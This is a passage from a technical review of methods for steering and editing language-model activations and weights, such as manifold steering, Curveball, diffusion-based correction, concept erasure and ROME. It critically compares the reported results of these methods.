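The pullback paths recovered much of the curve for three tasks and less than half of it for ages. This is better evidence than the energy scores, because differences in how much of the activation is replaced can't explain why a path bends in a particular direction.

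It doesn't show that the curve is the only route to natural outputs. For every task except weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues penalised the search for departing from the usual norms, because it could otherwise take a shortcut through activations with large norms. The R² scores also exclude movement in directions where the activation curve barely extends. Activations off the curve can evidently produce similar outputs, which fits Grant and colleagues' finding that some shifts are harmless.

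### Grids and a video model

The same approach works with more than one coordinate. In one test, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 × 5 grid. They gave Llama a list of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring points. The model learned from the prompt which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid.

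Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the vertical position while the horizontal position stayed nearly the same, and moving along the other did the reverse. Steering along straight lines again produced jumps. A 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder gave similar results. These words have no such arrangement in ordinary text, so the model must have built the geometry while reading the prompt.

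Another test used a small network trained to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. Steering the car's position along the fitted curve made the car move smoothly uphill in the predicted frames. Steering along the straight line made it blur and then jump to its destination. The curve folds back on itself in this network, so distant positions can have similar activations. The correlation between straight-line distance and distance along the behaviour manifold was only 0.06.

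In the reverse test on this network, pullback paths were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. This result is less convincing than it looks, because Wurgaft and colleagues computed the network's "outputs" from how close an activation was to each point on the fitted activation curve, so matching natural outputs almost requires staying near the curve. The video frames are more convincing, because the network generated them without using the fitted curve.

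### Steering a belief about a distribution

Steering along a curved path can also prevent a specific side effect. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. They call the model's internal estimate of the distribution a belief, and describe it by its mean and standard deviation.

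Activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed a curve, which the paper calls a belief manifold. Varying the standard deviation while keeping the mean at 500 produced another curve.

The steering task was to move the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700, the simple method, moved the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Following the curve moved the mean and kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

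A test that checked only the mean could pass a badly wrong output. For example, an equal mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 has the target mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

The unsteered model can also produce a wide distribution. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, it adjusted its mean quickly, but its spread increased and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the widening under straight-line steering, though an unwanted side effect, doesn't prove that steering put the model in a state it never enters by itself.

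Sarfati and colleagues also steered with the directions that linear classifiers use to recognise each mean. Adding the difference between the classifier directions for 700 and 300 also widened the distribution. Moving gradually through the directions for the means in between preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Combining curves is harder than steering along one. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any mean and standard deviation by adding the shift along one curve to the shift along the other. The predictions did not match the measured average activations, so the two quantities interact. To control both, a developer would have to map combinations of the two as well as each curve. They present the steering results as plots without summary scores, and all their steering tests involve lists of numbers.

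### Curveball steering

Weekdays and means have known values in a known order, but for a behaviour such as power-seeking, developers usually have only examples with and without it. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only such examples.

It uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis to describe each activation with about 20 coordinates. In ordinary principal component analysis, each coordinate is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. With a polynomial kernel, the coordinates can also include squares, cubes and products of those numbers, so a straight step in the new coordinates can correspond to a curved path through activation space.

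Write φ(h) for the coordinates of an activation h, and φ⁻¹ for the approximate conversion back. Raval and colleagues average the coordinates of each group of examples and subtract one average from the other to get a direction z, scaled to length 1. At every generated token, the steered activation is

h′ = h + φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) − φ⁻¹(φ(h))

where α is the steering strength. Subtracting the last term preserves everything in h that the coordinates failed to capture.

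As a simplified example, suppose natural activations lie on the curve (x, x²), with x as the only coordinate along it. Increasing x by 1 shifts the activation (0, 0) by (1, 1), but it shifts (1, 1) by (1, 3). An activation slightly off the curve, such as (1, 1.5), moves to (2, 4.5) and stays 0.5 above the curve. The size and direction of the shift therefore depend on where the activation starts, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same shift to every activation.

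Raval and colleagues compared the method with straight-line steering on two small models. For the first four behaviours, each score is the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For the other four, each score is the increase in a language model's rating of written answers, out of 100. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

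| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5 Mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5 Mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
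| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than straight-line steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight comparisons of written answers. On Llama, straight-line steering was much better at producing humour and rudeness. These scores measure how strongly each method can steer, but they don't measure how much capability the model loses under each method when the wanted effect is equally strong.

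Curveball's gains might also come from adapting to each activation, whether or not the underlying shape is a smooth curve. When Raval and colleagues divided the corrigibility activations into clusters, the best steering direction differed between clusters, so several local steering vectors might provide some of the same benefit. Curveball also takes more computation, because it compares every new activation with thousands of stored training examples.

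### The distance ratio

Raval and colleagues argue that activation space is curved because paths that follow the data are longer than straight lines. They measure this with a distortion ratio:

ratio = distance along the manifold / straight-line distance

The ratio of the distance along a surface to the straight-line distance is 1 when the surface is flat. On the weekday circle, Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart along the circle and 1.95 apart in a straight line, so the ratio is 1.38.

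To estimate the ratio in real models, they trained several autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct it. For each of four behaviours, they measured the ratio for 500 random pairs of activations. Many ratios were well above 1, and the typical ratio differed between behaviours.

These ratios are weak evidence of curvature because the numerator and denominator use different scales. The distance along the manifold is measured in reconstructed activations, while the straight-line distance is measured between the compressed codes. If the activations lay on a flat sheet and the autoencoder shrank every distance to a third, the ratio would be 3 even without curvature. The method is also designed to lengthen paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree.

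### Learning the geometry from outputs

Manifold steering needs the correct answer to every prompt and a decision about whether the values form a loop or a line. The method in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the geometry from the model's output probabilities. It needs a list of the words that count as answers, such as the seven weekdays, but no labels for individual prompts.

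Like COAST, it gives some movements a higher cost than others. COAST uses one cost matrix for all activations at a given place in the model, whereas here the matrix G(h) changes with the activation. A small step δ costs √(δᵀG(h)δ), and the method looks for the path with the lowest total cost. Mathematicians call such a G a Riemannian metric. If every direction costs the same everywhere, the cheapest path is a straight line. The cost that Oozeer and colleagues want to use is

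G(h) = J(h)ᵀJ(h) + εI

J(h) measures how much a slight change in each number in the activation changes the square root of each output probability. Steps that change the output a lot receive a large penalty. The small number ε adds a slight penalty to every step, even those that don't change the output.

Computing J requires running the model's later layers at every point on the path. To avoid this, the researchers trained a small network to convert activations into codes, so that the distance between two codes matched the difference between the corresponding outputs. In the weekday experiment, they also computed J exactly. The paths found with the network and with exact J differed on average by 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and using the network took about 30 seconds per path instead of three minutes.

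They tested the method on an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The energies cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones because the model version and prompts differ.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Final target probability, line or spline | Final target probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
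| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned path produced the most natural outputs for weekdays and months and the least natural for letters and ages. It also gave the target answer a higher final probability on every task. But it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the straight line and the spline replaced only the part along 64 directions.

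The line and the spline have identical final scores because all paths between the same two values end at the same target. The final probabilities depend only on how much of the activation the method replaces, so they can't be evidence for the path's shape.

Another result suggests that the amount replaced matters more than the learned geometry. In all 22 tests that Oozeer and colleagues ran on versions trained within the 64 directions, performance was almost exactly the same as with the straight line. They did not test a straight line that replaces all 4,096 numbers, which they list as follow-up work. Without that comparison, the close match between the learned and exact paths is hard to interpret, because both searches began from a straight line and might have stayed near it.

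The comparison between the straight line and the spline is fairer than the one by Wurgaft and colleagues, because both interventions replaced the same part of the activation. The two paths had almost equal energies, and the straight line was slightly better for months and ages. This weakens the case for curved paths but doesn't refute it, because both interventions steered weakly. For weekdays, the most probable next word was a weekday at fewer than 5% of the steps. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to the part of the activation that was left unchanged. That can't be the whole explanation, since manifold steering left the same part unchanged in the original experiment and still moved the answer from day to day.

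The learned path is also less suited to passing through values in order. It is optimised to keep the total change in output small, with no requirement to visit every age between 36 and 91. It passed through 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline.

### Where curved steering applies

Steering along curves is best supported for concepts with known, ordered values. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry of refusal and flattery may be harder for developers to infer from a model's outputs. There is no standard list of degrees of refusal whose representations could be averaged and connected into a curve. They also measured effects on only the next token, while a steered conversation may run to hundreds of tokens.

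The steering path matters most when a developer wants an intermediate value. To make the model answer "Thursday", the developer could insert Thursday's average activation directly, and the route from Monday would be irrelevant. But to set an age, or to raise an estimated mean without widening the distribution, the developer would use points between the ends of the path.

Replacing an activation is also riskier than adjusting it. These experiments overwrote the last token's activation just before a one-word answer, when little else depended on it. In a longer answer, the same activation might hold the topic, the language or a step in a calculation. Replacing all 4,096 numbers with an average would erase the details that distinguish one prompt from another. Curveball avoids this by adjusting the existing activation, and manifold steering limits the loss by changing only the 64 directions.

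The main results of all four studies concern how natural the outputs are or how strongly the model responds, and don't include capability tests such as MMLU or GSM8K. Natural output doesn't guarantee capability, because a model steered to "Wednesday" can produce a natural set of probabilities for the wrong question. The energy score also treats all words outside the list as one category, so it can't distinguish a sensible alternative from nonsense.

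### When a straight line is good enough

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from the company where many of the manifold-steering researchers work, accepts that straight-line steering succeeds when the concept itself lies on a straight line. A gentle curve may be close enough. How close depends on the length of the step as well as the shape, as the weekday circle shows:

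| From Monday to | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle | Ratio | Gap between the two paths at their midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| Wednesday | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Thursday | 1.95 | 2.69 | 1.38 | 0.78 |

The circle is equally curved everywhere, so a straight line between two points on it strays less when the points are closer together. The line from Monday to Tuesday stays close to the circle, and three such steps, through Tuesday and Wednesday, would reach Thursday without ever being more than 0.10 from it. If a developer already has average activations for the intermediate values, connecting them with straight lines may therefore provide most of the benefit of a spline.

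Raval and colleagues tested how curvature affects steering, using artificial data. They placed two groups of points on spheres within a 512-dimensional space and steered from one group towards the other. They set the radius to 10/κ, where κ is the curvature, and varied κ from 0.1 to 20. Below a curvature of 2, Curveball and straight-line steering performed similarly. Above about 8, straight-line steering pushed points far from the sphere, while Curveball remained stable. In the most curved cases, Curveball moved points about a third as far from the sphere as straight-line steering did.

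This result supports steering in a straight line when curvature is low, but the experiment also changed the size of the steps relative to the sphere. The radius shrank from 100 to 0.5 while the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so a given strength was 200 times larger relative to the smallest sphere than to the largest. Straight-line steering may have failed at high curvature because the steps were far too long for such small spheres, and a lower strength might have avoided much of the damage.

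For a real concept with intermediate values, a more direct check than the distortion ratio is to average the activations for a middle value, such as a mean of 500, and measure how far that average lies from the straight line between the ends. If the gap is small compared with the normal variation among activations for that value, a curved path would correct little. If it is large, the next step is to test how each path affects abilities unrelated to the concept, with both paths producing the same level of the wanted effect and replacing the same part of the activation.

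## Bringing changed activations back to their natural distribution

Behaviours such as toxicity or a writing style have no known curve to follow, but developers can still try to keep steered activations natural. They can steer as usual and then correct the result with a model of natural activations. The same model works with any steering vector, but it has no information about which part of a shift was intended. Alternatively, developers can learn a change that produces natural activations without a later correction. This gives the change a definite target, but most methods need new training for each behaviour.

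Neither approach can make an activation exactly natural. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely results in an activation that no prompt could produce. This holds even for a tiny, harmless vector, so in practice "natural" has to mean statistically similar to the activations of real text.

### Correcting activations with a diffusion model

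The Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a diffusion model that learns to remove noise added to real activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained GLPs on one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, collected while the models processed web text.

During training, they mix each activation h with random noise ε:

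h_t = (1 − t)h + tε

where t is between 0 and 1. The GLP receives h_t and t and learns to predict ε − h, the direction from the activation to the noise. Moving the opposite way in small steps removes the noise. Correcting a steered activation takes four steps:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale each coordinate by its usual mean and spread, then mix the result with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5).
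3. Use the GLP to remove the noise in about 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and pass the activation to the next layer.

The noise hides fine detail, and the GLP replaces that detail with values common in natural activations. Ideally, the steered concept is strong enough to survive both steps.

Larger GLPs with more training had lower loss and gave better steering results. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the training loss followed the formula 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169), where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Using 60 times as much computation therefore halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that deeper GLPs match real activations better.

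Luo and colleagues compared generated and real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the averages and covariances of two sets differ. For the larger Llama, the distance was 5.93 between generated and real activations and 2.60 between two sets of real ones. Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions scored 6.91. The paper's description of generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones is therefore too generous for this model.

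### What the correction gains and costs

Luo and colleagues tested the correction when steering towards 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three personas and positive sentiment. In all three tests, the correction let the model express the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. In one example, they steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama towards positive sentiment as it continued a sentence about government plans. It wrote a number with a long run of zeros under ordinary steering, but described a new railway line when they used the correction and a stronger vector.

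The comparison covers a range of steering strengths, so weaker steering can't explain this gain. The result is evidence that where an activation lands matters as well as how far it moves. But the correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than an average activation, a strength at which the text is often already poor. The paper's matched examples of an "evil" persona scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The steering tests also didn't include MMLU, GSM8K or similar measures of capability.

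Some of the fluency scores may be misleading. In the larger sentiment test, Luo and colleagues measured fluency by the model's own loss on the generated text. By this measure, text that repeated "I was a very good student" was as fluent as the corrected version. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) notes that several studies have found such likelihood scores unreliable for judging generated text.

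For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the correction takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself, because the GLP has 3.4 billion parameters and the published procedure runs it 19 times per token. By comparison, COAST slowed generation by at most 4%.

### How denoising can remove the wanted change

A simplified case shows which changes survive. Suppose natural activations follow a bell curve along the steering direction, with standard deviation s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With equal amounts of activation and noise, an ideal denoiser preserves on average this share of the shift:

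s / √(1 + s²)

| Natural spread along the direction | Share of the shift that survives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

Denoising thus removes most of a shift along a direction in which activations vary little. This helps if the shift was an error but undoes the steering if the shift was intended. Denoising also affects information that was in the activation before steering, and Salfati found that GPT-2 depends on many directions with little variance. Adding less noise preserves more of both the intended change and the errors. Luo and colleagues did not report how much of each steering vector survived, though the higher concept scores show that enough did in their tests.

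*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by giving the correction model a description of the intended behaviour. It moves an activation partway back towards noise under a description of its current behaviour, then forwards under a description of the target behaviour. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how far back the activation goes. UniSteer had the highest average scores for target personality traits on all three models tested, but these averages include only answers with coherence scores above 40, so they don't measure how often steering produced incoherent text.

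### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of rearranging one set of points to match another with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty usually grows with the distance moved. The earth mover's distance that Grant and colleagues used is this smallest total.

Suppose one coordinate has values of 0, 1 and 2 in toxic texts and 10, 12 and 14 in harmless ones. Adding the difference of averages, 11, to the toxic values gives 11, 12 and 13, which have the right average but too little spread. Pairing the values in order minimises the total squared distance they move, and the map 2x + 10 then reproduces the harmless values exactly. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, point out that for Gaussian distributions, adding the difference of averages is optimal only if both groups have the same covariance.

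CHaRS divides each group of activations into clusters and uses optimal transport to match clusters between the groups. It then moves each activation by a mixture of the cluster shifts, giving nearby clusters more weight. This should suit a concept such as toxicity, which includes both threats and obscenity.

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, found that CHaRS and adding a difference of averages at every layer were statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and perplexity. Makarov also proved that no matter how the clusters are matched, the average of their shifts, weighted by cluster size, equals the ordinary difference of averages. CHaRS can therefore behave differently only if it combines the shifts for some activations in proportions that differ from the cluster sizes, which it rarely does with its default settings.

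A version with 32 clusters that gave more weight to the nearest ones resulted in 37–39% less toxicity than steering with a difference of averages on Gemma 2 2B, and 51–61% less on Granite 3.1 2B. Its text was also slightly more fluent when Makarov matched the two methods on toxicity. But an almost constant shift built from the same clusters also resulted in 14–30% less toxicity than the difference of averages, so part of the gain may come from a better overall direction.

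### Training maps across layers

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced LinEAS, which replaces each number z in an activation with ωz + b, where ω and b are learned separately for each coordinate. An earlier method, Lin-AcT, fits the same kind of map one layer at a time. LinEAS trains the maps for all chosen layers together, because a change in one layer alters what later layers receive. To compute the training loss at each layer, LinEAS sorts each coordinate's values from the steered texts and from the target texts, pairs them in order and adds up the squared differences.

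LinEAS needed only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Training took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Lin-AcT. The table shows the share of toxic answers to prompts designed to provoke them, followed by MMLU accuracy.

| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, Lin-AcT | Toxic, LinEAS | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, Lin-AcT | MMLU, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
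| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6% | 11.1% | 12.1% | 48.3% | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 73.6% |

Both methods lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. Joint training clearly reduced toxicity further on Gemma but made little difference elsewhere. Gemma's perplexity rose from 14.8 to 15.5 with LinEAS but stayed at 14.8 with Lin-AcT, so some of the extra reduction may come from a stronger intervention.

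Adding an ordinary difference of averages at every layer did far more damage, cutting Gemma's MMLU score to 26.9%. This doesn't show that matching distributions is necessary, because Rodríguez and colleagues tested that method at only one fixed strength, and the shifts accumulate as the residual stream carries each addition forward.

Another LinEAS result supports making smaller changes. After adding a penalty that discourages unnecessary changes, LinEAS altered only about 1% of the activation values in Qwen 7B. Toxicity stayed about as low as before, while perplexity and MMLU improved. Joint training also made maps easier to combine. When maps for two concepts were applied to Gemma, both concepts appeared in 19% of texts with LinEAS and 1.3% with Lin-AcT, compared with 17% when the prompt asked for both.

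Matching each coordinate separately doesn't guarantee natural activations. Suppose the natural ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The pair (0, 1) and (1, 0) has the same values in each coordinate, so the LinEAS loss would be zero, yet neither activation is natural. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), matching coordinates separately is a compromise, made because thousands of coordinates are hard to compare jointly with few samples. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that LinEAS and Lin-AcT also average activations over each text's tokens before fitting, so the activations of individual tokens may match the natural ones less well.

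### Flows that move each activation differently

FLAS, a method that Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, describe, moves an activation in several small steps. A trained network v chooses each step from the current activation h, the progress t so far and a written description c of the concept:

new h = h + (T / N) × v(h, t, c)

N is the number of steps, usually three, and T sets the strength. The network also uses the activations of earlier tokens, so two tokens can follow different paths for the same concept.

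The table shows AxBench's combined score for concept presence, instruction following and fluency on concepts not in the training data. HyperSteer uses a network to generate one steering vector for each description.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS had a clear advantage on the smaller model but only a slight one over prompting on the larger. On the larger model, its fluency stayed high as T rose from 0.5 to 4, while three simpler steering methods collapsed at high strengths. SPLIT's higher scores came from only ten AxBench concepts, so they aren't directly comparable to FLAS's.

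Taking several steps helps. With Gemma 2 2B, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten. But Jin and colleagues trained FLAS to make suitable text probable and never required its activations to match natural ones, so this improvement isn't evidence that natural activations protect fluency. The FLAS network for that model also has 98 million parameters and was trained on about 16,000 concepts, which makes it far more flexible than a single vector.

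### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is a useful test of these ideas because both of its goals are measurable. It should remove one piece of information from activations and preserve the rest. For example, a developer might want to remove a person's gender from the representation of a biography but keep their profession.

Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, now a standard method, in 2023. It makes the smallest linear change, measured by average squared distance, that stops linear classifiers from learning the concept. For a concept with two values, the formula is

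h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance. The fraction estimates how strongly h expresses the concept, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ. Both groups then have the same average, so a linear classifier trained with a standard loss does no better than one that gives the same output for every activation.

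A non-linear classifier may still tell the groups apart. If one group has values of −1 and 1 and the other has −2 and 2, both averages are zero, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove this remaining information without leaving the manifold. Their method repeats four steps for 60 rounds:

1. Use a non-linear classifier to find the direction in which each activation's concept score changes fastest. Retrain the classifier every eight rounds.
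2. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the classifier's direction that lies along these, with more weight where the neighbours vary more.
4. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most 10% of its average distance to the neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most.

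Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 paired each of 40 attributes of face images with each of two sets of attributes to preserve. They trained a new non-linear classifier to test whether the erased concept could still be detected, and another to measure damage to the information they wanted to keep.

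The next table covers the language-model settings. Leakage is the new classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, in percentage points. The averages include only settings in which a method stayed within the allowed loss of accuracy on the preserved information.

| Method | Leakage, up to 1 point lost | Settings within limit | Leakage, up to 5 points lost | Settings within limit |
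|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 of 39 | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 of 39 | 1.8 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 38 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without manifold limits | 5.7 | 20 of 39 | 10.0 | 32 of 39 |

On images, MANCE++ stayed within the one-point limit for 39 of 40 attributes when the preserved attributes were weakly correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when they were strongly correlated. MANCE took about eight minutes on one language-model setting, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

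The version in the last row of the table lacks both the manifold constraint and the individual limits on distance, so the comparison can't show that the constraint alone is responsible for the gain. Avitan and colleagues gave this version the average step multiplier from MANCE++, which doesn't equalise the distances moved. Suppose two activations have components of 0.02 and 1 along the erasure direction. In MANCE's formula, they need multipliers of 50 and 1 to move a distance of 1 each. Giving both the average multiplier, 25.5, would move them by 0.51 and 25.5. The unconstrained version may therefore have done worse because it moved some activations too far. A fairer test would remove the projection onto the neighbours' directions and keep every distance limit.

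The experiments also measured damage only with classifiers, not by putting the edited activations back into the language models and testing reasoning or writing.

### Typical activations in the wrong context

An activation can look natural and still be wrong for its text. For example, erasure could stop a classifier from recovering gender by giving half of the women's biographies activations typical of men's, and half of the men's biographies activations typical of women's. Every activation would look natural, but half would not match their biographies. Similarly, replacing the activation for "The capital of France is" with the one for "The capital of Japan is" leaves a natural activation that leads to the wrong answer.

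The GLP can't detect this kind of error. It learns how common an activation is across all text, but the language model needs one that fits the preceding words. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the GLP treats each token independently, and they suggest also giving it the original activation.

Their own measurements show that a little context is lost even without steering. When they added noise to activations from ordinary text and removed it with the GLP, the language model's loss rose by 0.051, equivalent to about 5% higher perplexity. With the same GLP on the instruction-tuned model, the loss rose by 0.086. An average over ordinary tokens may hide larger increases on tokens that depend on one precise detail, such as a number in a calculation.

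In one steering example, Luo and colleagues amplified a feature for names and dates and asked the model to solve a cubic equation. After correction, the model invented a history of the equation, full of dates, instead of solving it. Ordinary steering also failed to solve it, so the correction didn't necessarily cause the error. But the corrected answer matched the feature better and scored slightly higher for fluency, despite ignoring the question.

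There is some indirect evidence that adapting to context helps. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) adjusts the steering strength at each token. With this method, activations stayed closer to those of a model prompted to show the same behaviour than they did with constant-strength steering. One of the paper's three measures was an earth mover's distance in only two directions, which can miss many differences. In FLAS, the score on Gemma 2 2B fell modestly, from 1.015 to 0.969, when the steering network was prevented from using other tokens.

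For some prompts, it is best to leave the activation unchanged. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports that several strong methods improved TruthfulQA scores but substantially lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores. Its method checks whether a prompt's activation resembles the examples used to fit the steering, and weakens or skips the intervention if it doesn't. A maths question can then keep its original activation, which is already natural and fits the question.

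## Editing one fact in the weights

Unlike gated steering, an edit to the weights can't skip unrelated prompts, because the changed matrix processes every token of every later prompt. Whether editing one fact disturbs another therefore depends on how similar the matrix's inputs are for the two facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method that much of the later work builds on. ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as the Space Needle, the city it stands in, and Seattle. An edit replaces the answer, for example with Paris.

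### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues first looked for the part of the model that recalls such facts. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and they save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved activation at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carries information about the fact.

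Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward block recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention block. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the end of its name.

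*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that ROME edits a preset layer instead of tracing each new fact. The layer is chosen from averaged results, and in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J it is layer 6.

### Calculating the edit

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, and the second, W, turns that list into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table. Its input for a fact is the key, k, and its output, Wk, is the value. An edit takes three steps:

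1. **Compute the key.** Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the subject, and average the inputs that W receives at the subject's last token. Call the result k\*.
2. **Choose the value.** Search for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. A KL-divergence penalty keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
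3. **Change the weights.** Alter W so that k\* produces v\*, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C describes how large keys are along each direction, and which directions tend to occur together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one. It has the same form as a rank-one LoRA adapter, but ROME calculates it directly from one fact.

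Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table covers 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the share of prompts on which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column covers prompts about similar subjects to which the old answer also applies, and gives the share on which the model still assigned that answer the higher probability.

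| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these methods that carried the new answer over to paraphrases without changing the answers for many similar subjects. However, fifteen volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited form of fine-tuning. An edit also works in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark.

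### Why other facts change too

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what ROME's formula does to every other key. For a key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = p × (v\* − Wk\*), where p = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

All the changes therefore lie along one line, and p determines how far each output moves. The value of p is 1 for the edited key, and 0 for another key only if the two keys are perpendicular after C has rescaled them.

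As an invented example, let k\* = (1, 1) and C = diag(9, 1), so keys are usually much larger along the first axis. The key (1, 0) then has a p of 0.1, and (0, 1) has a p of 0.9. Without C, both would be 0.5. Like COAST's cost matrix, C shifts damage away from the directions that are prominent in ordinary text and onto the others.

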